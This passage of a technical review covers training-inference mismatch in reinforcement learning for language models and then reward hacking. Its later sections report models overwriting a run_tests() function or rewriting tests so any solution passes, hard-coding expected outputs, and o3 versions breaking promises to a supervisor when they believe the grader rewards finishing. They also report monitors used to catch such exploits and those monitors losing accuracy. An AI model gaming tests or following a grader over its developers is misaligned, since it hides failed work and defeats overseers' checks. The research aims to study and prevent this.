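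GRPO runs with Qwen3-1.7B, a batch size of 64 and four updates per batch gave a similar result. Here developers have two ways to get the old policy's probabilities, and both failed:

| Sampling program | Source of the old probabilities | Training reward |
|---|---|---|
| VeXact | Both programs agree | Stayed around 0.93 |
| vLLM | Training program recalculates them | Fell from 0.87 to 0.40 by step 650, partly recovered, then dropped to nearly zero after step 1,665 |
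| vLLM | Sampling program passes them on | Fell to about 0.4 |

VeXact also remained stable with two more random seeds, and it did better than vLLM on a Llama model and on a different training set.

When the training program recalculates the sampled tokens' probabilities, the ratio compares that program only with itself. The ratio starts at 1 however much the sampling and training programs disagree, so the mismatch can't trigger clipping. KL estimates based on this ratio stayed almost flat for the first 700 steps, while reward was already falling.

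Passing on the sampling program's probabilities corrects the denominator, but the gradient still improves the policy as the training program computes it. Some of that improvement may not carry over to the sampling program. In the first ten steps of training on GSM8K, 17.3% of tokens changed probability in the direction opposite to their advantage. With VeXact, none did. This is surprising because all tokens share the same weights, so an update for one usually changes the probabilities of others.

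The study gives strong evidence that mismatch can cause collapse. It does not explain why mismatch grows during training.

### Correcting the mismatch with importance sampling

Importance sampling multiplies each update by the mismatch ratio $k$, so that samples count for less if the sampling program produces them too often. Very large ratios would make the updates erratic, so developers limit them in one of two ways:

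$$w_{\rm truncated}=\min(k,C),\qquad w_{\rm masked}=\begin{cases}k & \text{if } k\le C\\ 0 & \text{if } k>C\end{cases}$$

If the limit $C$ is 2, truncation reduces a ratio of 5 to 2, while masking sets it to 0. Both leave a ratio of 0.5 unchanged.

Developers can apply either rule to single tokens or to the product of the ratios over a whole answer. Li and Liu (2025) analyzed the bias and variance of each choice. Token-level correction does not account for the different beginnings the two programs would have written, which leaves a bias that can grow with the square of the answer's length. Whole-answer correction removes this bias, but its variance can grow like $(1+\chi^2)^T$, where $T$ is the length and $\chi^2$ is the variance of a single token's ratio. With errors of 0.01, $\chi^2$ is about 0.0001, and the expression is 2.7 for 10,000 tokens and 148 for 50,000.

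Experiments have produced conflicting results on which correction works. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1.5B model with four updates per batch. Token-level truncation only postponed collapse, while whole-answer masking prevented it, but the model learned slowly. *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with one update per batch and found that only token-level truncation prevented collapse. Most of the other corrections ended in a worse collapse than no correction.

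The VeXact study came closest to its mismatch-free run by truncating token ratios at 2 and rejecting whole answers with too much total mismatch. As printed, the second rule adds up $k_t-1-\log k_t$ over the answer and rejects totals above 0.001. With errors of 0.01 per token, an answer would exceed that limit after about 20 tokens, so the software may average the terms instead.

These corrections also take computing time. GRPO implementations usually need an extra pass through the model to calculate $k$, and this pass takes about a quarter of all training computation.

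### Is number precision the root cause?

Qi and colleagues argue that BF16 itself is the problem. FP16, an older format, also has 16 bits but spends more of them on precision:

| | BF16 | FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| Bits for precision | 7 | 10 |
| Bits for range | 8 | 5 |
| Next number after 1 | 1.0078 | 1.00098 |
| Largest number | $3.4\times10^{38}$ | $6.6\times10^{4}$ |

BF16's wide range is useful in pre-training. FP16 has a narrower range and can round small gradients to zero, so the training program multiplies the loss by a large factor before computing the gradients, then divides the gradients by the same factor. Standard training software already does this.

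When both programs used FP16, the mismatch over whole answers was about 24 times smaller than with BF16. The researchers then trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 1,460 problems that it had solved in 20% to 80% of 40 attempts, so a sound method should eventually solve nearly all of them. Each step used 64 problems with eight rollouts each. In BF16, GRPO's training accuracy peaked at 73% in one software package and 84% in another before declining. Whole-answer masking in BF16 reached 95% on the training problems and 34% on AIME 2024. With FP16, training accuracy reached 99% and the AIME score 39%, and even a basic policy gradient with importance sampling beat every corrected BF16 method.

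Two other training setups were also stable in FP16 but not in BF16. In BF16, a LoRA run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapsed after about 600 steps, and a 3B model based on Llama became unstable after about 150.

This result did not hold in some other studies. When Zhang and colleagues switched their Qwen3-4B-Base run to FP16, it collapsed much as before. Yu, Zhao and colleagues trained a small mixture-of-experts model on GSM8K, and its average accuracy on five tests was 31.0% with both FP16 and uncorrected BF16.

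Using the same number format for sampling and training may also matter more than using a precise one. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) reports that sampling in FP8 while training in BF16 produced a larger mismatch in larger mixture-of-experts models. Using FP8 for both removed the part of the mismatch caused by the difference in format, even though FP8 is much less precise than BF16.

When developers do mix formats, correction is important. In *FP8-RL*, Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA trained Qwen3-8B-Base in BF16 on FP8 rollouts, with 32 prompts per update and 16 rollouts per prompt. Accuracy matched that of an all-BF16 run when they used token-level truncation and was lower without it. For a 30B mixture-of-experts model, keeping the router (the part that picks the experts) in BF16 brought the mismatch close to that of BF16 sampling. This comparison covered only 200 steps, and the mismatch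 in the mixture-of-experts runs kept growing in either format.

### Is it an optimisation problem?

Zhang and colleagues argue that training itself makes the mismatch worse. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 13,000 mathematics problems, with 64 prompts per step, 16 rollouts per prompt and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. Around step 300, validation accuracy collapsed and the mismatch rose sharply. The gradient norm was also rising, although it should shrink as a model fits its training data. The researchers inferred from this that noise increasingly dominated the gradient.

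Their argument for a lower learning rate starts from a standard bound on the progress of one update:

$$\mathbb{E}[J_{\rm new}]-J\ \ge\ \eta\Big(1-\frac{L\eta}{2}\Big)\lVert g\rVert^2+\eta(1-L\eta)\,\langle g,b\rangle-\frac{L\eta^2}{2}\big(V+\lVert b\rVert^2\big)$$

$J$ is the expected reward, $\eta$ the learning rate and $g$ the true gradient. The estimated gradient has bias $b$ and variance $V$, and $L$ is an upper bound on how quickly the true gradient can change. When $\eta$ is small, halving it roughly halves the first two terms but quarters the last term, which is the penalty for noise.

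At a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, the mismatch stayed low, but a run that only learned ten times more slowly would also avoid collapse until about step 3,000. Zhang and colleagues reply that the slow run did not just follow the same course as the fast one at a slower pace, because its progress surged around step 1,500.

A permanently low rate wastes time early on, so they developed a schedule that uses answer length as its trigger. In the 4B run, average length jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 110. They prove that the error in the gradient is at most a constant times $T^2$, where $T$ is the answer length:

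1. At each token, the two programs' distributions differ by at most a small amount $\Delta$.
2. These differences accumulate, so the distributions over the first $t$ tokens can differ by an amount proportional to $t\Delta$.
3. Adding this up over all $T$ positions gives a total proportional to $T^2\Delta$.

Tripling the length therefore raises the limit ninefold, though the actual error may grow less.

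The schedule halves the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. The recommended interval is about 1.8 times the step at which length surged. For the 4B model, the interval was 204 steps, so the rate fell to $5\times10^{-7}$ at step 204 and $2.5\times10^{-7}$ at step 408. Training stayed stable, and peak accuracy was higher than at a constant rate. An interval of 125 steps also worked, but 250 only delayed the collapse. For Qwen3-8B-Base, length surged at step 90 and an interval of 160 steps worked best.

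The schedule also stabilised the FP16 run and a run with token-level masking, both of which had collapsed without it. But the factor of 1.8 comes from trying three intervals on each of two related models, so it is only a starting point for other runs.

### Can the training objective widen the mismatch?

Dong and colleagues offer a third explanation, which they call objective-level hacking. If something systematically changes how much certain tokens count, the policy optimises a slightly different objective. For the mismatch, the extra term is approximately

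$$\Delta\mathcal{J}\approx\sum_{i,t}\mathrm{Cov}\Big(X_{i,t},\,\frac{1}{k_{i,t}}\Big)$$

where $X_{i,t}$ is a token's contribution to the intended objective. The policy can increase this term by making the two programs disagree in a useful pattern, without giving better answers. Unlike reward hacking, this does not require any flaw in the scorer.

They tested the idea on Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 128 problems per step, 16 rollouts per problem and four updates. Token-level truncation slowed the growth of the mismatch. Although clipping is meant to stabilise training, stronger clipping sped up the growth. The mismatch grew fastest with an upper clipping limit of 1.20 and slowest with 1.28, although even the strictest setting clipped only about 0.3% of tokens. GSPO, which clips whole answers, showed no such growth.

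The most informative experiment began with that stable GSPO setup. The researchers multiplied the weight of every token with a probability below 0.1 by 1.2, 2 or 3. The mismatch grew in each case, and faster with larger multipliers. It also grew when they reduced the weight of these tokens. A consistent bias in either direction therefore widened the mismatch, but giving every token a random weight averaging 1 had no unusual effect.

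Dong and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which bias increases the mismatch, which then adds more bias. This would explain why going back to an earlier checkpoint did not prevent collapse. Several GSPO runs in the ScaleRL experiments diverged, so GSPO does not always avoid the problem.

### Which experiments separate the explanations

The most plausible account is that rounding and routing differences start the mismatch, and training then moves the weights to values where the same differences have larger effects. Rounding alone can't explain why the mismatch grows, because smaller updates kept it low in the learning-rate experiment, where the programs and number format stayed the same. Bad optimisation can't be the only cause either, since changing only the sampling program prevented collapse in the VeXact results.

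The random-weight experiment is only weak evidence against gradient noise as the cause, because independent random weights largely cancel out over the millions of tokens in a batch. The noise that Zhang and colleagues describe may not cancel this way.

A more decisive experiment would repeat their 4B run with VeXact at the original learning rate. If training still collapsed at step 300, the mismatch would be a symptom in that run. If training remained stable, the lower learning rate would probably work by limiting the mismatch.

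### Qwen's first-order argument and routing replay

Zheng and colleagues, on Alibaba's Qwen team, asked when token-by-token training improves the reward for whole answers at all. Let $r_t=k_t\rho_t$ be a token's full ratio and $R$ the answer's reward. The exact gradient weights every token by the product of all the ratios, while the token-level gradient uses each token's own ratio:

$$\nabla J_{\rm answer}=\mathbb{E}\Big[(r_1 r_2\cdots r_T)\,R\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o_t)\Big],\qquad \nabla J_{\rm token}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\,R\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o_t)\Big]$$

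The token-level objective matches the exact one when every ratio is 1, and it is a first-order approximation that works only when the ratios are close to 1. If each of 10,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.0001, the exact weight is the product of those ratios, about 2.7, but each token-level weight is still 1.0001. The mismatch between sampling and training software therefore has to stay small, and the rollouts have to be recent.

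The team tested this on a model based on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, using 4,096 mathematics problems. Each update used 64 prompts, with 16 answers of up to 32,768 tokens for each prompt. They sampled in FP8 and trained in BF16 to create a large mismatch.

With one update per batch, a basic policy gradient with importance sampling was the most stable method and scored highest. Without the importance-sampling correction, training quickly collapsed and entropy fell sharply. Dividing the loss by answer length, as GRPO does, kept training stable but lowered the final score.

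With two, four or eight updates per batch, training also needed clipping and routing replay. Routing replay makes the training program reuse earlier choices of experts, and it comes in two versions:

- **R2** reuses the experts that the training program picked with the old weights. This stops updates from changing the routing partway through a batch.
- **R3** reuses the experts that the sampling program picked. This also removes routing differences between the two programs.

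Both versions have the drawback of training the model with experts that its own router might not select. R2 changes nothing in the first update of each batch, while R3 affects every update. R2 did better with two updates per batch, and R3 did better with four or eight, where R2 eventually became unstable. With one update per batch, R3 reduced the mismatch but did not improve performance. The paper that introduced R3 had reported a benefit with one update, but its longest run was 180 steps and its experiments used BF16 for sampling.

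Zheng and colleagues compared training with and without clipping and found clipping essential. Dong and colleagues compared different clipping limits, without routing replay, and found that stricter clipping widened the mismatch. These results are compatible, since some clipping may be necessary even if too much is harmful.

In a separate experiment, the Qwen team trained three versions of a smaller model, each of which had first imitated a different teacher. With a stable recipe, all three reached similar scores. Aphale and Liu found lasting differences between starting checkpoints, but their checkpoints differed in the amount of imitation training rather than in the teacher.

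### A cap that depends on confidence

A fixed limit on $k$ treats likely and unlikely tokens differently. Let $p$ be the token's probability in the training program, $q$ its probability in the sampling program, and $d$ the ratio of the odds, $\frac{p}{1-p}$ divided by $\frac{q}{1-q}$. Yu, Zhao and colleagues start from the identity

$$k=p+(1-p)\,d$$

If $d$ is 3.3, the ratio is 3.07 for a token with $p=0.1$ and 1.023 for a token with $p=0.99$. The programs disagree equally in both cases, but a fixed cap of 2 affects only the unlikely token. *Taming the Tail* (2025) makes a related point, that the possible error in a token's log-probability shrinks for likely tokens but not for unlikely ones.

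In the researchers' measurements, the spread of $\log d$ was nearly the same at every confidence level. They therefore limit $d$ to $1+\lambda$, which is the same as limiting the weight to

$$w=\min\{k,\ 1+\lambda(1-p)\}$$

This method, called calibrated importance sampling, sets $\lambda$ to 2.3. For very likely tokens, the software replaces $1-p$ with 0.005, because otherwise the cap would act on rounding errors in the stored log-probabilities.

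They trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K with three random seeds each. The table shows average accuracy over five mathematics tests, in percent.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Full ratio, no limit | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Token-level truncation | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
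| Masking outside a fixed range (IcePop) | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| FP16 | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| GSPO | 28.9 | 36.5 | 69.2 |
| Calibrated importance sampling | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

The new method came first on all three models, but its lead over the runner-up was only 0.4 to 0.7 points, about the same as the variation between seeds.

An additional test on Qwen1.5-MoE supports the reasoning behind the cap more strongly. A fixed cap of 1.13 truncated about as many tokens as the new method, 4.3% against 3.8%, but average accuracy fell to 8.9%. The choice of tokens to restrict can therefore matter more than their number. The researchers measured the trained model at step 86, so the method still needs testing in runs of many hundreds of steps.

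## How reward hacking grows with training steps

Reward hacking raises the training reward, unlike most of the failures described so far, which eventually lower it and so show up in the ordinary reward curve. The policy learns to score well without doing the task, and training makes that behaviour more common, as it would any behaviour that earns reward.

Researchers first measured the problem carefully with reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used one large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. When they optimised a policy against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score roughly followed

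$$R_{\rm gold}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The peak is at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. With the illustrative values $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is 2.7 and is back to zero when $d$ is 7.4. Longer runs usually move the policy further from where it started, so extra steps can undo earlier gains. Language models used as judges can have similar weaknesses, and so can programs that check answers.

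### From 0.09% to 79% in 200 steps

A coding experiment with Qwen3-4B shows how quickly a rare exploit can become dominant. Researchers trained the model with GRPO on medium and hard problems from the programming-exercise site LeetCode. Each step used 256 rollouts, 16 per prompt, and training used LoRA at a learning rate of $7\times10^{-5}$. In the prompt, the researchers told the model that a function named run_tests() would check its solution, but not that it could write this function itself. If it did, its version replaced the real tests.

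Before training, 0.09% of answers used this loophole or tried to, which is about one rollout every four steps. The exploit took hold within 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, the model hacked 79% of the evaluation problems and solved another 14% but replaced the tests anyway. A model trained without the loophole almost never hacked a problem or replaced the tests.

The exploit spreads in four stages:

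1. **Sampling.** At a rate of 0.09%, a group of 16 rollouts has a 1.4% chance of containing an exploit.
2. **Reward.** If the exploit is the only rollout in its group to earn full reward, its advantage is +3.87. If half the group earns full reward, its advantage is only +1. Exploits therefore gain most on problems that the policy can't solve honestly.
3. **Update.** Training makes every token of that rollout more probable. Because all prompts share the same weights, the exploit also becomes more likely on other problems.
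4. **Repetition.** The policy now samples the exploit more often, so it gets more chances to earn reward.

In the simplified update from the discussion of entropy, an option is reinforced in proportion to its probability. If a rare exploit's advantage stays constant, each doubling of its frequency takes about half as many steps as the one before. A run can therefore show almost no reward hacking for a long time, and then the exploit can become common within a few dozen steps. GRPO reduces this acceleration somewhat because it gives rarer successes a larger advantage.

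The training reward doesn't reveal reward hacking, because an exploit earns as much as a correct solution. The true reward can therefore fall unnoticed. Late in some runs, the model kept replacing the tests but went from writing correct solutions to writing wrong ones.

The researchers also checked whether the model had misunderstood the prompt. In a single run with a more detailed explanation of the testing function, the model still learned to exploit it, but the hacking rate was only about 21%.

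### An exploit can disappear and come back

The growth is not always steady. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave two small models permission to rewrite the tests for LeetCode problems, without suggesting that they do so. They trained Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-instruct and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the same batch size and learning rate as in the Qwen3-4B experiment, and hacking went through three phases:

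- **Steps 0 to 10.** Many rollouts rewrote the tests from the very beginning, but most of these attempts failed. The models wrote real test cases, which their own solutions then did not pass.
- **Steps 10 to 25.** Test rewriting became less common, and the models mostly tried to solve the problems. They rarely succeeded.
- **From about step 25.** Test rewriting returned in a form that worked. The new tests only printed a message, so any solution passed.

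The pattern appeared with all five random seeds for both models. Someone who checked for hacking at step 20 might have concluded that training had removed it.

Wu and Tang attribute the return of hacking to a shortage of reward from correct solutions. When they switched to easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and the exploit did not return. Llama solved fewer, and the exploit still returned. They then limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, with limits ranging from 50 down to 10 out of 256. The lower the limit, the sooner hacking returned. This is good evidence for their explanation, because the limit changed the supply of reward from correct solutions without changing the problems.

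Training with the loophole also made Phi-4-mini worse at solving problems without hacking. After 200 steps, it hacked 99.9% of the test problems when it had write access. Without write access, it solved 1.2%, compared with 15.2% for a version trained without the loophole. It also scored lower on HumanEval, a separate programming test, at 57.3% against 68.2%.

### What determines when hacking takes over

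The step at which hacking takes over varies widely. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 runs across 33 training recipes, using LeetCode problems and Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The runs produced more than 19.3 million rollouts and took about 9,000 GPU-hours. Most runs used the run_tests() loophole, while a smaller set let the model earn full reward by passing only the examples shown in the prompt.

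Onset here means the first step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts exploit the reward, or the last step if a run never reaches that level. The count of exploits includes correct solutions that come with rigged tests, so it is broader than the count behind the 79% in the earlier Qwen3-4B experiment.

A model's hacking rate before training did not reliably predict how soon it reached onset. Some policies with a higher initial rate took considerably longer, and others that rarely hacked at first learned the exploit quickly. Learning rate, prompt order and the number of rollouts all affected the timing of onset. Timing also varied between runs of the same recipe, because it depends partly on which rollouts the policy happens to sample.

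#### Simulating a run before training

SimHack, the simulator that gives the paper its name, doesn't model the network's weights. For each prompt, it tracks only the probabilities of a correct answer, an exploit and anything else. One simulated step has two parts. The software first draws a batch of outcomes, $B_t$, from the current probabilities, $S_t$. It then updates the probabilities:

$$S_{t+1}\ \propto\ \alpha(B_t)\odot S_t+\beta(B_t)$$

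Here $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens tendencies that a prompt already has, and $\beta$ adds new ones. $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\propto$ means that the software rescales the three probabilities to sum to 1. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on outcomes across the whole batch, so a successful exploit on one prompt can make exploits more likely on another.

Suppose a prompt has probabilities of 0.20 for a correct answer, 0.01 for an exploit and 0.79 for anything else. If $\alpha$ doubles the exploit's share, $\beta$ adds 0.02 to it, and nothing else changes, the three numbers become 0.20, 0.04 and 0.79. After rescaling, the chance of an exploit is 0.039, almost four times as high. (The actual software applies the update to logits and smooths it over several steps.)

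Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6B model and used it to predict the median onset for eight recipes for the 4B model, with 100 simulations of each recipe. The error averaged 11.3%, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. Using the median of five real runs of each recipe to predict the median of five others was less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because the median of so few runs is noisy.

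One of the eight recipes makes the average errors look slightly too low. This recipe used a learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$ instead of $7\times10^{-5}$, and its error was exactly zero for both methods, probably because neither the real nor the simulated runs reached onset before they ended. Without it, the average error is 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the real runs, so the simulator is still clearly more accurate.

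The ten small runs together took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the 4B model. But the predictions covered the same pool of problems and the same loophole as the small runs, so they don't show that the simulator could predict an exploit that had never appeared in them.

#### Rollouts and prompt order

More rollouts per prompt can make reward hacking start at an earlier step, because the policy has more chances to find a rare exploit. Part of this effect comes from measuring the onset in steps, since a step with 64 rollouts per prompt samples four times as many answers as a step with 16. The larger rollout groups that helped NVIDIA's 1.5B model past its plateau could also lead to earlier hacking wherever the reward has a loophole.

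Reward hacking also began earlier when easy problems came first than with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when few honest answers compete with the exploit. That explanation fits the results from Phi-4-mini and Llama.

They then used the simulator to choose four new prompt orders and tested them in real runs. On average, hacking began 96.6% later than with four ordinary orders. The share of correct answers without hacking, measured before onset, was also 4.7% higher in relative terms. Delaying onset allows more useful training steps but does not remove the loophole.

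The simulator can also estimate which prompts spread hacking to other prompts. The three prompts with the strongest effect all involved crude shortcuts, such as a function that returned the right output for a few listed inputs and zero for everything else. These shortcuts were rare compared with ordinary mistakes that happened to pass the visible examples, but they eventually dominated training.

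### Exploits learned before reinforcement learning

A model can also learn an exploit from the examples it imitates before reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this with an arithmetic game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file for its solution and the file containing the test. The proxy reward is whether the test passes. The true reward, which the researchers kept out of training, is whether the expression reaches the original target with the original numbers.

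Eight models were first trained with reinforcement learning alone, using 32 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six got better at the actual game.

The six other models were then trained to imitate 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the test. About 1.2% of these (fewer than 190) were exploits that o4-mini had written without any prompting. After imitation training, the models still almost never hacked. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, hacking emerged within 100 steps of reinforcement learning and rose to between 80% and 90%, while true reward fell. Llama-3.1-8B's hacking rate stayed near zero, and the smaller models didn't show the same sustained hacking.

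The proportion of exploits seems to matter more than their number. In a second experiment, Khalifa and colleagues kept the imitation set at 2,000 solutions and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them exploits. In the three small models they tested, hacking started latest and rose most slowly at 5%. Even at 5%, or only 100 exploits, Llama-3.2-3B eventually hacked about 80% of the time. Its hacking rate had stayed below 20% with the larger dataset, which contained more exploits.

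The cheating carried over to other tasks. Among Qwen2.5-7B's HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests, 3% relied on cheating in the original model and 38% did after reinforcement learning on the arithmetic game. The model now wrote the expected outputs directly into its code instead of rewriting the tests. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano identified the cheating, and its labels agreed moderately to substantially with those of human annotators.

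Removing the exploits before imitation training worked best. In Qwen2.5-7B, hacking then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition. This method requires checking the true reward only once, on a fixed set of examples, but it can't prevent exploits that a policy discovers by itself, as two of the eight models did.

### Penalising or discarding detected exploits

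If a monitor can spot exploits during training, developers can lower their reward or leave them out of the update. Suppose a group of 16 rollouts has four correct answers, four exploits and eight wrong answers. Without a monitor, correct answers and exploits both have an advantage of +1. If a penalty reduces the exploits' reward to zero, their advantage becomes −0.58, and training makes them less likely. If developers discard the exploits instead, training doesn't directly make them more or less likely.

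The researchers behind the LeetCode experiment with Qwen3-4B compared the two approaches, with three random seeds per setup:

| Monitor | Penalising | Discarding |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect detection | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| Probe reading the model's internal activations | 0% hacking | One run learned to hack |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge | No run above 20% hacking | Two of three runs learned to hack |

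Even with perfect detection, hacking still rose slowly when the software discarded detected exploits. The filter removed successful exploits but kept correct solutions that came with rigged tests, so the model wrote rigged tests increasingly often. Discarding also shrinks the batch. In one run, the software eventually removed more than half of the rollouts, which gave undetected exploits more influence.

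When a monitor wrongly flags good code, a penalty teaches the policy to avoid such code, whereas discarding the sample only wastes it. With equally accurate monitors, discarding preserved coding performance 2.3% better. A more accurate monitor did not always prevent hacking better. The probe was only about 80% accurate during training, but a penalty based on it prevented hacking in every run, while one run penalised by a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy still learned to hack. In the runs that learned to hack, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training.

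#### How large a penalty has to be

Khalifa and colleagues reduced the reward for an exploit from 1 to 0.75, 0.50 or 0.25. Although an exploit still received more reward than a failed attempt, which received zero, all three penalties brought hacking below 20%, and the true reward kept improving. A strict instruction not to touch the tests also suppressed hacking, but the true reward fell to zero.

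Wu and Tang's results suggest that mild penalties can fail on harder tasks. Their monitor measures how strongly a rollout activates an internal direction associated with taking shortcuts. They reduce the reward of rollouts that score above the group's average, either by subtracting from it or by multiplying it by a factor. The table shows the results for Phi-4-mini.

| Training | Problems hacked, with write access | Problems solved, without it |
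|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Shortcut direction suppressed while sampling | 72.3% | 6.1% |
| Subtracting from the reward | 64.8% | 4.2% |
| Penalty from Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge | 31.6% | 8.1% |
| Multiplying the reward | 24.9% | 12.0% |
| No loophole during training | 2.5% | 15.2% |

The printed formulas help explain the difference. An exploit receives a reward of 3.5, while an honest solution that runs but fails the tests receives 0.5. For an exploit one standard deviation above its group's average, subtraction at the setting used in the table leaves a reward of 1.5, which is still higher than the honest solution's 0.5. Multiplication reduces the exploit's reward to −1.6. At half that strength, multiplication leaves 0.9, again above 0.5, and the hacking rate was 84.0%.

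Together, these experiments suggest that how large the penalty must be depends on how often honest attempts succeed. If a group contains correct answers, a small penalty is enough to rank exploits below them. If it contains only exploits and failures, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the penalty, as it did with the length penalties. For example, four exploits with a reward of 0.25 in a group with twelve failures at 0 each get an advantage of +1.73, the same as if they had received full reward. On hard problems, the penalty therefore has to reduce an exploit's reward to that of an honest failure or lower.

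### Rewards from the model's own agreement or confidence

Some methods use no external checks. One samples several answers and rewards those that match the most common one. Others reward the policy for being confident. These methods train without reference solutions, but the policy can raise its reward by becoming more confident in wrong answers.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show why. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy gives the majority answer, and let $\lambda$ be the strength of a KL penalty towards the current policy. If training fully optimised the majority reward at each round, the new probability would be

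$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\lambda}}{p\,e^{1/\lambda}+1-p}$$

With $\lambda=1$, the formula raises the probability of a majority answer from 40% to 64%, then 83%, then 93% over three updates. In practice, each update achieves only part of this increase. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is correct. He et al. prove that if the majority answer stays the same, the policy converges on it completely.

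Researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, rewarding the model for matching its own most common answer worked as well as rewards based on the correct solutions, because the most common answer was right often enough. Later, this majority reward kept rising while accuracy on separate tests fell. The researchers tuned the sampling temperature, minibatch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts for five such rewards, but performance eventually got worse under nearly every setting. The most stable combination still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

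The form of the failure depended on the reward:

- Majority voting and self-certainty, which measures how far the policy's predictions are from uniform, declined slowly.
- Rewarding an answer's total probability made answers very short, because every extra token lowers the total.
- Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict.

With majority voting and 32 prompts per step, runs on 32 or 128 problems remained stable for 600 steps, while runs on 512 or more collapsed. He et al. suggest that on small datasets the model memorises a few answers without changing its general behaviour much. The policy's KL divergence from its starting point reached only 0.057 with 32 problems, about half as much as with 512. In one test, nearly all of the 32 majority answers were wrong, yet scores on other mathematics problems still improved. Majority voting is therefore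 more useful for adapting a model to a small set of questions than for a long general run.

#### The model collapse step

The timing of this collapse may help developers choose a model for ordinary reinforcement learning. He and colleagues define the model collapse step as the step at which reward accuracy, the agreement between the majority reward and the true reward, falls below 1%. A model whose confident answers are usually right should collapse later.

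With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. Models that collapsed later tended to gain more on AIME 2024 from ordinary training with correct solutions. The number of steps before collapse predicted these gains better than the gap between a model's success with 256 attempts and with one. Testing all seven models this way took 5.6 times fewer tokens than training them normally.

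The numbers fall into two clusters, three below 25 and four above 110, so the measure may separate strong candidates from weak ones better than it ranks similar models. He and colleagues also describe the measure as needing no correct solutions. That is true of the training, but detecting the collapse still requires them, because their definition of reward accuracy compares the majority reward with the correct solution.

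### Nine-token answers with a healthy reward

A reward can also recover from a collapse for the wrong reason. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to reason about two research ideas and predict which would score higher on a benchmark. The reward was 3 points for a correct prediction and −3 for a wrong one, plus up to 1 point for using the required format.

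As the run approached 24,000 steps, answers became much longer and the reward dropped sharply. Answer length then fell to nine tokens and stayed there, while the reward returned to its earlier level. The policy had stopped reasoning and wrote only the format markers and its prediction. On a reward chart, the run would appear to have recovered.

The run lasted 24,000 steps but used only about 96,000 rollouts, fewer than the 35-step run described earlier, because each step had one problem and four rollouts.

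Whether this counts as hacking depends on what the developers wanted. Mule and colleagues report 72.7% accuracy for the model trained this way and 71.4% for a version that kept its reasoning, so the predictions were no worse. But they also wanted explanations, and the reward only checked for the markers around them. When they penalised answers shorter than 600 characters, the model repeated three or four sentences before answering. Training the model to imitate a small set of reasoning examples before applying the same reinforcement-learning algorithm worked better, and the model continued to give coherent explanations.

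### Does long training teach reward-seeking in general?

A more worrying possibility than the specific exploits above is that long training teaches a model to work out what its grader rewards and do that, even when its users or developers want something else. This is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

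In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. If the two copies then behave differently, each following the preference its documents gave the grader, the model is responding to its beliefs about reward.

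In one test, the model could complete a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

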